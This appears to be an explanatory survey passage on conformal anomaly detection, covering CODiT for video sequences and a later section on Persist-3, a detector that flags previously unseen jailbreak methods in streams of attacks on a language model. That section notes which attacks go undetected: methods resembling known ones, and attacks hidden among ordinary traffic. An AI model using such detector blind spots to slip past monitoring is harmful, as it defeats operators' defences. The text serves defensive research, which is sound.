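Some anomalies are visible only in the order of the images. If a camera freezes and repeats one normal image, every image looks normal by itself. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) therefore scores windows of 16 consecutive images. It trains a network to recognise whether a window has been played at double speed, shuffled, fully reversed, reversed only in its second half, or left unchanged. The non-conformity score is the network's error on this task, which tends to be higher for unfamiliar kinds of motion.

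The detector applies 20 randomly chosen alterations to each window, computes a p-value for each alteration and combines the p-values with Fisher's method. To make the calibration windows independent, it takes only one from each recorded drive. The next table gives the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) windows detected at a false-alarm rate of 10% in simulated driving. The β-VAE detector is another autoencoder method, and the optical-flow detector measures how parts of the picture move between images.

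| Condition | Cai and Koutsoukos | β-VAE | Optical flow | CODiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 2.3% | 2.8% | 28.0% | 98.1% |
| Snow | 0% | 99.7% | 78.2% | 86.5% |
| Night | 1.8% | 71.9% | 0.4% | 94.6% |

The detector by Cai and Koutsoukos caught almost nothing here, although it had missed nothing in its own rain test. Results from one simulated setting may therefore be a poor guide to performance in another. CODiT did well on all three conditions, and beat the optical-flow detector on frozen cameras and real videos of skidding cars. On walking patterns, with healthy people as the normal data, its AUROC was 94.2% for Huntington's disease but only 68.6% for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, where a simple baseline reached 78.3%.

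The claimed bound on false alarms is doubtful. Fisher's method requires independent p-values, but all 20 come from the same window. A normal window that is hard to recognise after one alteration is probably hard to recognise after others. The weather experiment also had only 13 calibration drives, so no single p-value could be below 1/14. If a normal window scored higher than all 13 drives every time, Fisher's method would combine its 20 p-values of 1/14 into one below one in a million. Summing the errors before calibration, as iDECODe does for single images, would avoid this problem.

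The measured false-alarm rate matched ε on average in a check with five alterations and about 860 calibration windows, so the dependence may have been weak there. Kaur and colleagues also note that their guarantee for a sequence requires a new calibration set for every window. They reuse one set, so if it happens to be unrepresentative, it affects the whole drive.

### Recognising a new kind of jailbreak

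*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (October 2026) applies conformal p-values to a stream of attacks on a language model to test whether the prompts still come from one of the known jailbreak methods or from a new one. A switch between two known methods should not raise an alarm.

The detector, Persist-3, reduces the model's hidden representation of each prompt to at most 32 numbers and computes its Mahalanobis distance from each known method. Separate calibration prompts for each method turn these distances into one p-value per method. The detector then follows three steps:

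1. For each known method, average −ln p over the last ten prompts. The average is about 1 if the prompts come from that method and higher if they do not.
2. Take the smallest of these averages, which belongs to the known method that best explains the ten prompts.
3. Raise an alarm if this smallest average reaches the threshold three times in a row.

Taking the smallest average is essential because a prompt from a known method usually has small p-values for all the other methods. Bonferroni's rule depends on the smallest p-value, so it would raise an alarm during any ordinary attack.

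The experiments used four language models and eleven jailbreak methods, with each method treated in turn as the unknown one. Each stream had 1,000 prompts and switched jailbreak methods halfway through. The main alternative, SR-DKW, uses p-values with a safety correction and accumulates evidence over the whole stream. The thresholds came from streams that contained only known methods.

| Detector | Unseen methods detected | False alarms in 1,835 streams without a switch |
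|---|---|---|
| Persist-3 | 45.8% | 0 |
| SR-DKW, whole stream | 64.8% | 0 |
| SR-DKW, last ten prompts | 37.7% | not comparable |

SR-DKW's advantage comes from its longer memory, since it did worse than Persist-3 when limited to ten prompts. Weak evidence that never stands out in ten prompts can add up over hundreds. But old evidence still affects the result after the attacker changes methods, whereas Persist-3 depends only on the last 12 prompts. An uncorrected version of the cumulative detector found 72.0% of unseen methods but raised eight false alarms.

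Most of the missed methods resembled a known one. Across the eleven methods, the detection rate had a correlation of 0.98 with the distance from the nearest known method, as measured by the average evidence. Testing more prompts helps only if the average evidence is above the threshold. If it is below, averaging over a longer window makes an alarm less likely.

The study also replayed recorded attacks through two existing defences and sent every prompt after an alarm to stricter review. Persist-3 raised the share of successful attacks blocked from 39.7% to 47.1% for one defence and from 30.4% to 37.4% for the other. SR-DKW raised it to 49.7% and 40.0%. Every 100 additional reviews stopped only five to eight more attacks, and the calculation assumes that a review always prevents the harm.

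The streams contained only attack prompts, while a real service receives them mixed with ordinary requests. An operator would first need another detector to pick out the attacks, and any attack it missed would never reach Persist-3.
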